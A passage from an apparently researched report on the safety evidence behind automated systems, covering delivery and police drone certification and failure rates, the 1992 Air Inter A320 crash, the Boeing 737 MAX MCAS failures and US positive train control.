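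A type certificate doesn't necessarily show that a drone can detect and avoid other aircraft. The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Amazon Logistics, Inc. MK27-2 Unmanned Aircraft* (2022), which covers the MK30's predecessor, requires the maker to demonstrate this ability only if it asks to have it included. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the maker to describe how its drone would stay clear of other aircraft, because pilots do not easily see most drones. The FAA agreed to require a description of any collision-avoidance equipment the maker wanted to include, and otherwise relied on limits on where the drone may fly. These limits make an encounter less likely, but they don't help a drone avoid a helicopter it does encounter.

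### Other drones and lost signals

Drones can also collide with each other. Operators reduce this risk mainly by sharing their planned routes before take-off, so that software can delay or reroute a flight that would pass too close to another. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly, because *n* drones make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten drones and 4,950 for 100. One company can schedule its own flights to avoid each other, but several companies flying over the same town need a common service to coordinate their flights.

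When civil drones use a mobile network for their control link, one mast failure can cause a lost link for many aircraft at once, and they may all turn for home at the same moment on routes that nobody planned together. The FAA's criteria for the MK27-2 require a drone that loses its link to carry out a preprogrammed action immediately. One commenter wanted the drone to wait 60 seconds, so that brief interruptions would not disrupt flights, but the FAA kept the requirement. At its top cruising speed of 60 knots, the MK27-2 would travel 1.85 kilometres in that time.

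Satellite navigation can fail because the signal is blocked, jammed, or spoofed, meaning that someone transmits a false position. The FAA treats a weak satellite signal as less serious than a lost control link, since a drone with poor reception on the ground may find a good signal above the trees. The maker must still show by test that losing satellite navigation won't make the drone go out of control or leave its permitted area. Cameras and motion sensors can help the drone meet this requirement. Losing satellite signals can also weaken detect-and-avoid, because ADS-B transmitters normally get their position from the same satellites. A jammer near an airfield could therefore disrupt a drone's navigation and its warning of nearby aircraft at the same time.

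### From single permissions to type certificates

At first, the FAA approved commercial drones case by case. Amazon applied for an exemption from the normal flying rules on 9 July 2014, and the agency granted it nine months later in *Exemption No. 11290* (2015).

A general rule for small drones, Part 107, followed in 2016. It covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) and, as first written, required operators to keep them in sight, fly only in daylight and stay away from people not involved in the flight. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a university study for the FAA, notes that a remote pilot must be at least 16 and pass a knowledge test but doesn't have to demonstrate flying skill.

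Operators can apply for a waiver to fly at night, over people or beyond the pilot's sight. They must show that the risk would stay acceptable, according to the aviation magazine Vertical. ASSURE counted about 3,300 waivers for night flight by December 2019. Its researchers examined 50 of them and found that a common condition was training the crew to recognise the visual illusions that darkness causes. A waiver can therefore make a mitigation compulsory, but only for the operator who holds it.

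Heavier delivery drones need a type certificate or an exemption. Amazon started with an exemption that let its MK27 drone deliver parcels without an airworthiness certificate while the company worked towards one, according to the aviation news site PaxEx.Aero. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Amazon had proposed to begin by day and in areas with few people.

The FAA developed a route to type certification called durability and reliability testing. It is open to drones that the agency considers low-risk, which among other things fly no higher than 400 feet, avoid crowds and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. That ceiling is 1,000 times the Category 3 impact limit, so the "low-risk" label depends on crashes being rare and few people being underneath, rather than on crashes being gentle.

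In this testing, the maker flies the finished aircraft for a set number of hours. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020) calls for at least three aircraft and an unchanged design throughout. The maker passes if no failure makes a drone lose control, leave its area, break off its flight or make an emergency landing outside its recovery zone. In separate tests, the maker deliberately causes likely failures, and the drone has to stay under control and within its area.

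Europe's aviation regulator suggested that the FAA also require a structured process for writing critical software. The FAA replied that it meant to judge the system as a whole, and that successful flights would give enough confidence in the parts. This approach saves effort, but it makes the certificate depend heavily on the number of hours flown.

The FAA first estimated that the process would take 90 days, but after two and a half years ASSURE knew of only a few companies that had reached flight testing, roughly the midpoint. Some document reviews took more than three months, the FAA changed its templates, and many applicants had no background in aviation. In May 2020, Matternet announced that its M2 drone could begin durability and reliability testing (Matternet 2020). It announced the drone's type certificate 28 months later (Matternet 2022). AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*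 reports that the M2 was the first non-military drone to earn one, after a four-year evaluation.

### Part 108

Under the proposed Part 108, a general rule would replace most individual permissions for flight beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes new requirements for aircraft, operators, detect-and-avoid and outside services that support the flights. These services would include traffic management between drones, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

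The most disputed part concerns right of way. Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out or another approved device;
- it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- the two are in the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- they are over the most densely populated areas.

More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, and many objected that different rules in different places would cause confusion. A more basic problem, which the pilots' association had raised about the MK27-2, is that pilots can't give way to a drone they haven't seen. Giving drones priority therefore does little to prevent a collision with an aircraft that has no transmitter, unless its pilot has some other warning or the drone can detect the aircraft. A cheap portable transmitter would be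 a better fix, and the FAA reopened comments in January 2026 partly to ask about such devices.

Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and a presidential order had set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to the government shutdown and the new round of comments. A Department of Transportation official also said the department didn't want to commit to a particular technology. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, the White House office that reviews regulations has had the final text since 10 July 2026, and Congress's deadline is 7 December. The article also says GAO has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

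### Europe's risk-based method

European regulators base their requirements on the planned flight. Simple flights of small drones fall into an "open" category and need no individual approval. For riskier flights, operators use a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. They rate the chance of meeting other aircraft and the danger to people below, which depends on the drone's size and speed and the number of people it will fly over. A mitigation such as a parachute can lower the rating. The final rating determines how much evidence operators need about their equipment, training and procedures.

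ASSURE compares Part 107 to the open category and Part 107 waivers to the "specific" category above it. The European method has the advantage of setting different requirements for the same drone over a field and over a town. But it relies on the operator's description of the flight, which can be very inaccurate, as Alauda's paperwork was at Goodwood.

### What 360 hours can support

Amazon says the MK30 completed 1,070 hours of testing on more than 6,300 flights, which ended with 360 hours of "FAA certification flights". The company doesn't say that those 360 hours were free of failures. If they were, by the rule of three they support, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below

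3/360 = 1 failure in 120 hours.

The test flights lasted about 10 minutes on average, so this is about one failure in 700 flights. If all 1,070 hours had been free of failures, the limit would improve to about one in 360 hours. But that total includes early flights on a tether and in a cage, which are poor evidence about flights over a town.

Amazon projects up to 1,000 flights a day from each of six planned sites in Florida, according to FAA documents. At that rate, with 10-minute flights, drones from the six sites would fly a total of about 1,000 hours a day. The 360 hours alone are too few to rule out eight failures a day across these sites. Many such failures would be emergency landings, but if every one were a crash over a suburb like the one described earlier, a drone would hit somebody about once every four months.

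The true failure rate is probably much lower, judging by Amazon's other evidence. If engineers stop one of a drone's motors and the drone still lands safely, they have shown that it can survive that failure, even if motors rarely stop in service. Deliveries could also supply the missing flight hours. At full capacity, the six sites would take about ten months to fly the 300,000 hours needed to support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. People living under the routes would bear the risk in the meantime, and the hours would count as evidence only if Amazon recorded every failure.

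### Dust on the altitude sensors

Amazon soon had to correct a problem that its 1,070 hours of testing had not resolved. It began MK30 deliveries in Arizona and Texas in November 2024, then stopped them for two months in early 2025. According to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*, the official reason was that dust could interfere with the drone's altitude sensors. A wrong altitude reading would be especially dangerous because the drone descends to 13 feet over a garden. The pause also followed press reports of previously undisclosed test crashes.

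Amazon made changes, flew more than 5,000 further test flights, and resumed deliveries after the FAA approved the fix. TrasportoEuropa reports 5,166 flights totalling 908 hours, probably from the same test campaign. If no failures occurred in those hours, they support a failure rate below about one in 300 hours for the corrected drone.

Amazon's fix took two months, while the Air Force probably waited more than ten years for automatic landing on the Predator. Amazon owned all the MK30s and could stop flying them while it fixed them, which the Air Force could hardly do with its Predators during a war. Amazon also knew what to look for, whereas the investigators of the Orca crash in Warwickshire first had to find the cause.

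### Police drones

Many American police forces now keep drones in weatherproof docks and send them to emergency calls, often before an officer arrives. *Skydio Hits $4.4B on $110M Series F*, in the investor newsletter Sourcery, reports that more than 1,200 public safety agencies use drones made by the American company Skydio, double the number a year earlier. Skydio says customers in three countries were using 1,070 of its docks a year after the first delivery.

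Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, also claims a large improvement in reliability. *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR* (Lawrence, 2026) reports his figures that about 1 flight in 100 used to end with the drone failing to land back in its dock, that the rate is now about 1 in 1,000, and that the target is 1 in 10,000. Skydio's *Reliability dashboard* (2026) gives a success rate of 99.91 per cent for April to June 2026, or about one failure in 1,100 landings. That agrees with Bry's figure for the current rate, but both figures come from Skydio.

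A drone that misses its dock lands at another site chosen in advance, so the miss usually isn't an accident, but somebody has to fetch the drone. An agency that makes 100 flights a day would have to do this daily at the old rate, every ten days at the current one and about every hundred days at the target. Skydio could check fairly quickly whether it had met the target. Docked drones made nearly half of its almost 400,000 recorded customer flights that quarter, so even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 20 failures.

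Skydio recorded one incident in every 2,633 flights, or about 150 in the quarter. Technical faults caused roughly half, the most common being a failure to avoid an obstacle, and human error caused about 40 per cent. Many of the incidents caused by human error were crashes after pilots had switched off obstacle avoidance. Ten incidents were bird strikes. Skydio says docked flights have been three times as reliable as those that a pilot launches and lands with a hand controller, though the two kinds of flight may involve different work.

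A maker can know how often a fault occurs without knowing its cause. Skydio warned in a safety bulletin, *OSB Number* (2025), that the flight computer on its X10 drone could freeze about once in 55,600 flights. The motors then stop and the drone falls without warning. Skydio told pilots to limit time over risky areas and to hover above a safe landing place where possible. In April 2026 it said new software should make in-flight disruptions less likely, but it was still looking for the root cause.

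At the original rate, 400,000 flights would produce about seven such falls. Bry writes in *Transparency is fundamental to the success of Drone as First Responder* that Americans make about 250 million emergency calls a year and that some agencies already send drones to over a third of the calls within range. If drones went to a third of all calls, the same fault, at the same rate, would bring down about 1,500 drones a year.

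### One pilot for several drones

Bry argues that police forces can't expand these programmes if every drone needs its own operator. TBPN Digest's *Skydio CEO* (2026) reports that one person can already control up to four, and the FAA's criteria for the MK27-2 allow up to 20.

As with military drones, the danger is that two drones under one pilot get into trouble at once. If each drone needs the pilot's full attention 5 per cent of the time, and the drones' problems are independent, a pilot with four drones will have at least two needing attention at once 1.4 per cent of the time. With 20 drones, the figure rises to 26 per cent. Bad weather or a failed mobile network would make simultaneous problems more likely by affecting many drones together. So a drone in a large group must be able to reach a safe place and land without help, and testers should check this by causing problems for several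 drones at once.

### Which operations are mature

Drones under 250 grams, flown within sight and well away from other aircraft, come closest to passing the three-part test. Their low weight limits the harm from any failure, including an unforeseen one.

Docked police drones have flown enough for Skydio to measure their common failures, though an outside body should check its counts. They don't yet meet the standard for installed mitigations. Skydio has fitted some of its drones with parachutes, which had made 55 recoveries by September 2026, but it can't show that it has removed the computer fault until it knows the cause.

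The MK30 has backups for many of its known failures, but its published test hours are too few to justify dense traffic over a town. The evidence is weakest for encounters with crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Makers know about this hazard and have installed cameras to detect such aircraft, but Amazon's published accounts don't include the cameras' miss rate.

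## Cockpit automation and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners have a much longer safety record than drones, and regulators test them more strictly, but their makers introduced new failure modes in the 1980s when they put computers between the pilots and the controls. One is mode confusion, in which the crew believe the autopilot is in one mode while it is in another. Each mode follows a different kind of instruction. The autopilot may be working as designed, in which case no warning light comes on.

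### Minus 3.3 or minus 33

On 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg at night with 96 people on board. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the controller expected an approach to runway 05, but the pilots had planned a different one. They were almost over the airport when they learned that their plan would mean waiting for three departures. They accepted the controller's approach and had to prepare for it while he directed them back to its starting point.

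The captain noted that the descent path was 3.3 degrees. The A320's autopilot could follow either a descent angle or a vertical speed. The pilots set either one with the same knob, read it in the same window and switched between the two with a button. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The crew probably meant to set the angle but left the autopilot in vertical speed mode.

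The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation*. At a ground speed of 170 knots, or about 17,200 feet per minute, the angle of its path was

arctan(3,300 / 17,200) ≈ 11 degrees.

The pilots could not have felt the difference at first, because the autopilot limited how sharply it lowered the nose. A descent at 1,050 feet per minute began in the same way as one at 6,000. After about 30 seconds the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent, and at almost the same moment the first officer noted that they were nearly lined up with the runway. Fifteen seconds later an automatic voice called "two hundred", the height in feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the aircraft would drop 200 feet in less than four seconds. It hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

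The flight recorders did not store the autopilot's mode, so the investigators had to infer it. In the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), they compared the recorded flight with simulations of vertical speed mode and angle mode. In angle mode, the steepest setting the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, gave a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The autopilot also eased the nose up shortly before reaching its target, which should have happened at about 2,250 feet per minute in vertical speed mode and about 1,965 in angle mode. The recorder showed a jolt of the elevator at about 2,250, consistent with vertical speed mode.

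The simulations identified the mode but not the reason for it. The investigators thought a crew mix-up quite probable and a panel fault very improbable. They could not rule out a fault, because in September 1992 a panel was found to have passed a corrupted value to the autopilot.

### Why the certification flights were weak evidence

The A320's certification rules required the cockpit to show the crew which autopilot mode was active, and the position of a button was not enough. The panel showed the mode in small characters near the number. For broader aims such as avoiding confusion, the authorities relied on the judgement of experienced pilots. They also had four crews fly 50 real and 20 simulated flights, with staged failures and heavy workloads.

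Seventy flights are too few to reveal a rare mistake. If crews confused the two modes on one approach in 1,000, there would be a 93 per cent chance that none of the 70 flights would show it. The staged difficulties may have made errors more likely, but the evaluation pilots were familiar with the aircraft, whereas at Strasbourg the captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the first officer 61.

### Displays, training and rules

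After the accident, Airbus added two zeros to the vertical speed display, so that a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300". The FAA notes that no authority issued an airworthiness directive, the usual legal order to correct aircraft in service. So we can't tell from the redesign alone when every A320 had the new display.

The investigators wanted larger changes. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* called for the target value to appear on the main flight display as well. The investigators also noticed that the navigation screen gave a detailed map from above but no side view of the descent, which may have encouraged the crew to concentrate on lining up with the runway and neglect their height. But more information can help only up to a point. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes an Airbus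 engine failure in 2010 that bombarded the pilots with uncoordinated alarms.

Crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share information and check each other's actions, had become standard practice at airlines in the 1980s. But the two pilots at Strasbourg, who had never met before that day, left out several required calls. Within a month of the crash, the French authorities had warned airlines about the two modes and asked them to check their procedures and their crews' knowledge. The investigators doubted that this would be enough, because disruptions could weaken cross-checking however well crews were trained.

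The rules took longer to change. The FAA published a study of crews and cockpit automation in 1996. In April 2006, 14 years after the Strasbourg crash, it revised its autopilot rule to require designers to minimise crew errors and confusion.

### Ground-proximity warning

A ground-proximity warning system (GPWS) would probably have saved the aircraft, whatever caused its descent. It measures the aircraft's height above the ground with a radio altimeter and sounds an alarm when the aircraft gets too close. Engineers designed it to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground.

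The United States required GPWS on large airliners after a Boeing 727 without it hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974. In the five years before 1975, the country had averaged 2.8 accidents of this kind a year. Airlines finished fitting the system by the end of 1976, and from 1979 through 1989 there were three such accidents, about a tenth as many per year. The clearer charts and new air traffic procedures that also followed the 1974 crash may explain some of the decline.

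French trials of GPWS, which began in 1975, produced many false alarms, and officials concluded that the benefit was smaller than American studies had indicated. Their worry about false alarms was reasonable, since crews may learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. In 1978 France told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for air transport, that it would make an exception to the coming GPWS standard. It later told ICAO, in error, that it had no exceptions, and ICAO removed the French exception from its documents.

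Manufacturers improved the equipment, but France still did not require it. By the time of the Strasbourg crash, about 95 per cent of the world's airliners covered by the standard had GPWS, compared with about 75 per cent of the French ones. Air Inter had begun buying units for its A320s but had not installed any. Draft European rules would have made GPWS compulsory from March 1993, 14 months after the crash. GPWS had been a known mitigation for about 17 years, and the investigators concluded that it would most likely have prevented the accident.

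Early ground proximity warning systems (GPWS) could not always warn pilots of mountains in time. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. Its GPWS was working normally, but the shape of the terrain prevented it from giving enough warning. After that crash, regulators began to require terrain awareness systems, which compare the aircraft's position with a stored map and can warn of high ground ahead.

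### Accident rates by generation of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jet airliners into four generations by their cockpit technology.

| Generation | In service from | Cockpit technology | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft destroyed per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
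| 2 | 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's commands and can block a dangerous manoeuvre. All the rates are ten-year averages. They run to 2025 for the third and fourth generations, but end around 1981 for the first and around 2008 for the second, when few of these aircraft were still flying. The differences in the table therefore reflect both new cockpits and decades of improvements in training, airports and air traffic control.

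Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both averages cover the same years. Fourth-generation aircraft have between a quarter and a third of the fatal accident rate of third-generation aircraft. Airbus has a commercial interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus also left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

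The decline in particular kinds of accident is better evidence that the technology helped. The third generation of aircraft introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of controlled flight into terrain was 87 per cent lower than the second generation's. The fourth introduced computer limits on dangerous manoeuvres, and its rate of fatal loss of control in flight was 91 per cent lower than the third's.

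### Did accidents rise in the 1980s and 1990s?

Cummings told Physics Today that many people had to die in the 1980s and 1990s before designers learned these lessons. She pointed to a "little bump" in a graph of aircraft accidents. The magazine's caption calls it an increase in accident rates, but the graph shows the number of accidents each year, including those involving military and private aircraft.

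The number of flights also grew. Airbus counts 11.2 million airliner flights in 1985 and 15.8 million in 1995, so even at a constant accident rate, the yearly number of accidents would have risen by 41 per cent.

The airliner figures provide little evidence that the accident rate rose. Airbus reports that it has fallen steadily over the decades, though a rise lasting only a few years might not show in its ten-year averages. Cummings recalls commercial aircraft flying into mountains, but American accidents of this kind became rarer in the 1980s. Her claim could still be true of the new computerised aircraft in their first years. To test it, researchers would have to compare those aircraft with older types flown in the same years.

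She also says that during her three years flying the F-18, a fly-by-wire fighter, one person died each month on average, always because of problems between pilots and computers. That would be about 36 deaths, but the figure comes from her recollection, not an accident study. Her broader point doesn't depend on the graph, because Strasbourg is a well-investigated case of the kind of confusion she describes, and new technology can add one kind of accident while reducing the total.

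### What MCAS did

The MAX version of Boeing's 737 carried its first passengers in 2017. It had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle became too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds.

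A pilot could stop and reverse this movement with a switch on the control column. But if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again. With a working sensor, the reading fell as the nose dropped, and MCAS stopped. A faulty sensor could keep giving a high reading however far the nose dropped, so the cycle could repeat until the aircraft crashed.

### Two crashes in 132 days

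In October 2018, mechanics replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a two-month-old MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. The replacement was misaligned and read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew turned off the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta, but they did not report the problem fully. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry, found that the aircraft took off again on 29 October with the fault uncorrected.

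The new crew countered MCAS more than 20 times but did not use the cut-out switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. According to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had mentioned MCAS.

Boeing then issued a bulletin to pilots, and the FAA an emergency directive, on using the cut-out switches. This procedure proved very hard to carry out on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX had a sensor failure shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The pilots did use the switches, but the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force on the tail made the stabiliser too hard to move with the hand wheel. The electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed about six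 minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Airbus counts the MAX among third-generation aircraft, which have 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. Regulators grounded the MAX 22 months after its first passenger flight, when fewer than 400 were in service. Even if 400 had flown six times a day throughout, they would have made only about 1.6 million flights. Two fatal crashes in 1.6 million flights is about nine times the generation's rate, and the chance of two or more at the normal rate would be about 2 per cent. The MAX actually made far fewer flights, so its accident rate was even higher. New software had made a long-proven aircraft immature again, as Cummings's low readiness score for that software implies.

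### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". Engineers usually accept a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 400 aircraft each flying ten hours a day would have one about every 25 days, so the rating was safe only if pilots could deal with the failure almost every time.

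Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company did not examine repeated false activations of MCAS. The two Lion Air crews who faced the fault took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. MCAS could move the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and about 2.2 degrees, most of the system's full range, in eight seconds.

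Boeing had also reasoned that a pilot could overcome MCAS by pulling back on the control column. Investigators and Boeing tested this in a simulator in December 2018. The column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did nothing to reverse. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and did not fit the "major" rating.

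### The sensor that MCAS ignored

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Redundancy, the use of several parts so that the failure of one is not disastrous, was established practice long before the MAX. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement and switch off the function that depends on them, and with a third it can usually identify the faulty sensor and keep the function running. Two sensors would have been enough for MCAS, because pilots could safely fly the aircraft without it in normal conditions.

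The aircraft had a cockpit message to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display, which the Lion Air MAX did not have.

Airliner designers follow the principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophe. Boeing did not apply this principle to MCAS because it had underestimated the hazard and rated the system "major", a category that did not require such strict protection against single failures.

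An independent review could have corrected the rating. US law lets the FAA delegate some certification work to a manufacturer's staff, whom the agency supervises. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and did not fully explain the change to everyone at the FAA who needed to know. Bellamy (2019), in Aviation Today, reports that the Indonesian inquiry found that oversight of certification had broken down. A panel of international regulators also criticised Boeing's assumptions.

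### How Boeing and the FAA explained it

Boeing's original defence was that a false MCAS activation would resemble a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a checklist. This argument had some basis, since the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash recovered by using the cut-out switches. But a runaway stabiliser usually keeps moving, while MCAS stopped and started. The Lion Air pilots were also dealing with false stall and airspeed warnings.

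When the Indonesian report appeared in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that new software would prevent the flight control conditions in the accident from recurring. The Phnom Penh Post quoted Soerjanto Tjahjono, who headed the inquiry, as saying that Lion Air's staff had done their job with the information they had and that "everything points back to the manufacturer". His committee's report was less one-sided. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) describes nine contributing factors and concludes that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the disaster. Better maintenance or a fuller report from the previous crew might have prevented it. These failures don't excuse the design, because an airliner has to remain safe when a sensor fails and the crew has only ordinary skill.

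The FAA said it had followed its usual certification process. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not fixed. The agency still let the aircraft fly, relying on its emergency directive until Boeing could finish new software. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of the FAA's accident investigation division, told Insurance Journal (2019) that the Indonesian report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

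### The changes and the 20 months they took

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after several other countries had done so, and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020. Boeing and the airlines had to make these main changes before each aircraft returned to service:

- MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree by more than a set amount.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
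- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can no longer control the aircraft with the column.
- The message for a disagreement between the sensors works on every aircraft.
- Pilots have revised checklists and must practise in a simulator.
- Some of the stabiliser's wiring follows a new route, to keep one fault from affecting several wires.

Boeing had begun work on the software after the Lion Air crash, so the full delay was just over two years. In October 2019 Muilenburg said Boeing was making "daily" progress on testing the final version, and the FAA expected to need at least several more weeks to review it, according to Malaysiakini. Approval took another 13 months, partly because regulators had extended their review to the flight control computers, the wiring and pilot training. Every MAX already had both sensors, so comparing them did not require adding a new one.

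## Train control and the delay between a known fix and an installed one

American railways took about fifty years to install a system that stops a train when its driver fails to, whereas Boeing and the airlines fixed MCAS in about two years. On 20 August 1969, two Penn Central commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people and injuring 43. One train should have waited in a siding for the other to pass, but its conductor missed, ignored or misread the signal, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then recommended automatic train control. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which regulates rail safety, announced that positive train control (PTC), the modern form of automatic train control, was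 operating on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it.

### How positive train control works

In testimony to Congress, Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the Board, said PTC is meant to prevent four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering a section where people are working on the track, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position (Homendy 2019). GAO reported that almost all the railways chose systems that are added to their existing signals. The driver still controls the train, and the computer brakes only if the driver doesn't.

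A computer on the locomotive first works out the train's position, usually from satellite navigation and the turning of the wheels. It looks up that position in a stored track database, which holds the speed limits, gradients, signals and switches ahead. Radio messages supply whatever can change, such as a signal turning red or a crew starting work on the line. The computer then calculates how far the train needs to slow down:

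*d* = *v* *t* + (*v*² − *u*²) / (2*b*),

where *v* is the train's speed, *u* is the speed it must reach (zero at a red signal), *t* is the delay before the brakes take hold and *b* is the deceleration they produce. The highest speed from which the train can still slow in time, plotted against its position, is the braking curve. As the train nears the curve, a display warns the driver. If it reaches the curve, the computer applies the brakes.

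A freight train travelling at 50 mph needs 1.9 km to stop on level track if its brakes need 10 seconds to take hold and then slow it by 0.15 metres per second every second. On a slope falling by half a metre in every 100, gravity cancels a third of the braking, and the distance grows to 2.7 km. If the database has the wrong slope, the computer can therefore brake much too late. The computer also has only an estimate of the train's weight and the state of its brakes, so engineers add a margin. If the margin is too large, the system will stop trains that their drivers had under control.

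The same calculation applies to a curve. In December 2017 an Amtrak train south of Seattle entered a 30 mph curve at about 80 mph and derailed, killing three people. PTC would have had to start braking about 1.2 km before the curve, assuming a 3-second delay and a typical passenger train's deceleration of 0.5 m/s².

### From Darien to the law of 2008

The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents it investigated, from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019, that PTC could have prevented. Homendy said in a webcast that these accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883 (Trains, 2021). *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* (Associated Press) puts the property damage at nearly $385 million, based on the Board's records to May 2015. The count of 154 leaves out accidents that the Board did not investigate, and it is accurate only if PTC would have worked each time.

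Railway Age's *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* (2019) mocked the Board for claiming to have recommended PTC in 1969. The criticism is partly fair, because the Board originally asked for "automatic train control" and railways then had no satellite navigation. But simpler devices that stop a train at a red signal were already old, and one might have prevented the Darien collision.

For years the Federal Railroad Administration tried to persuade railways to install PTC voluntarily (FRA, 2010). Some did, but the agency said "prohibitive capital costs" kept most from doing so (quoted in Mercatus Center, *Positive Train Control*). In terms of the four states of a hazard described earlier, the danger had a remedy on paper and, on a few lines, in service.

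On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died. Thirty-four days later President Bush signed a law requiring positive train control (PTC) by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous cargoes. James Hall, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to make Congress act.

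### Twelve years from the law to full service

The Federal Railroad Administration proposed its detailed rules in July 2009 and published the final version on 15 January 2010 (*Supporting Justification Positive Train Control*, 2010). That left the railways just under six years to comply. The law covered 41 of them: the seven largest freight railways, Amtrak, 28 commuter railways and five smaller freight railways whose tracks carry passenger trains (*PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*, AASHTO Journal).

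Cost was the most obvious obstacle. The largest freight railways invested about $11.2 billion in train control, and commuter railways had to pay for it from public budgets that also covered ordinary repairs.

Radio also delayed installation. Locomotives, trackside equipment and control offices have to exchange messages, so each railway needed frequencies and a chain of antennas. Commuter railways run through large cities, where other users already held much of the suitable spectrum and several railways' transmissions could interfere with each other.

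The systems also had to be compatible, because American locomotives routinely run on other companies' tracks and their onboard equipment has to work with the local database and radio messages. Amtrak's system in the north-east relied on transponders between the rails, while the big freight railways relied on satellite positioning, so a locomotive that ran on both networks could need two sets of equipment. A railway that had finished its own installation could still have to wait for its neighbours.

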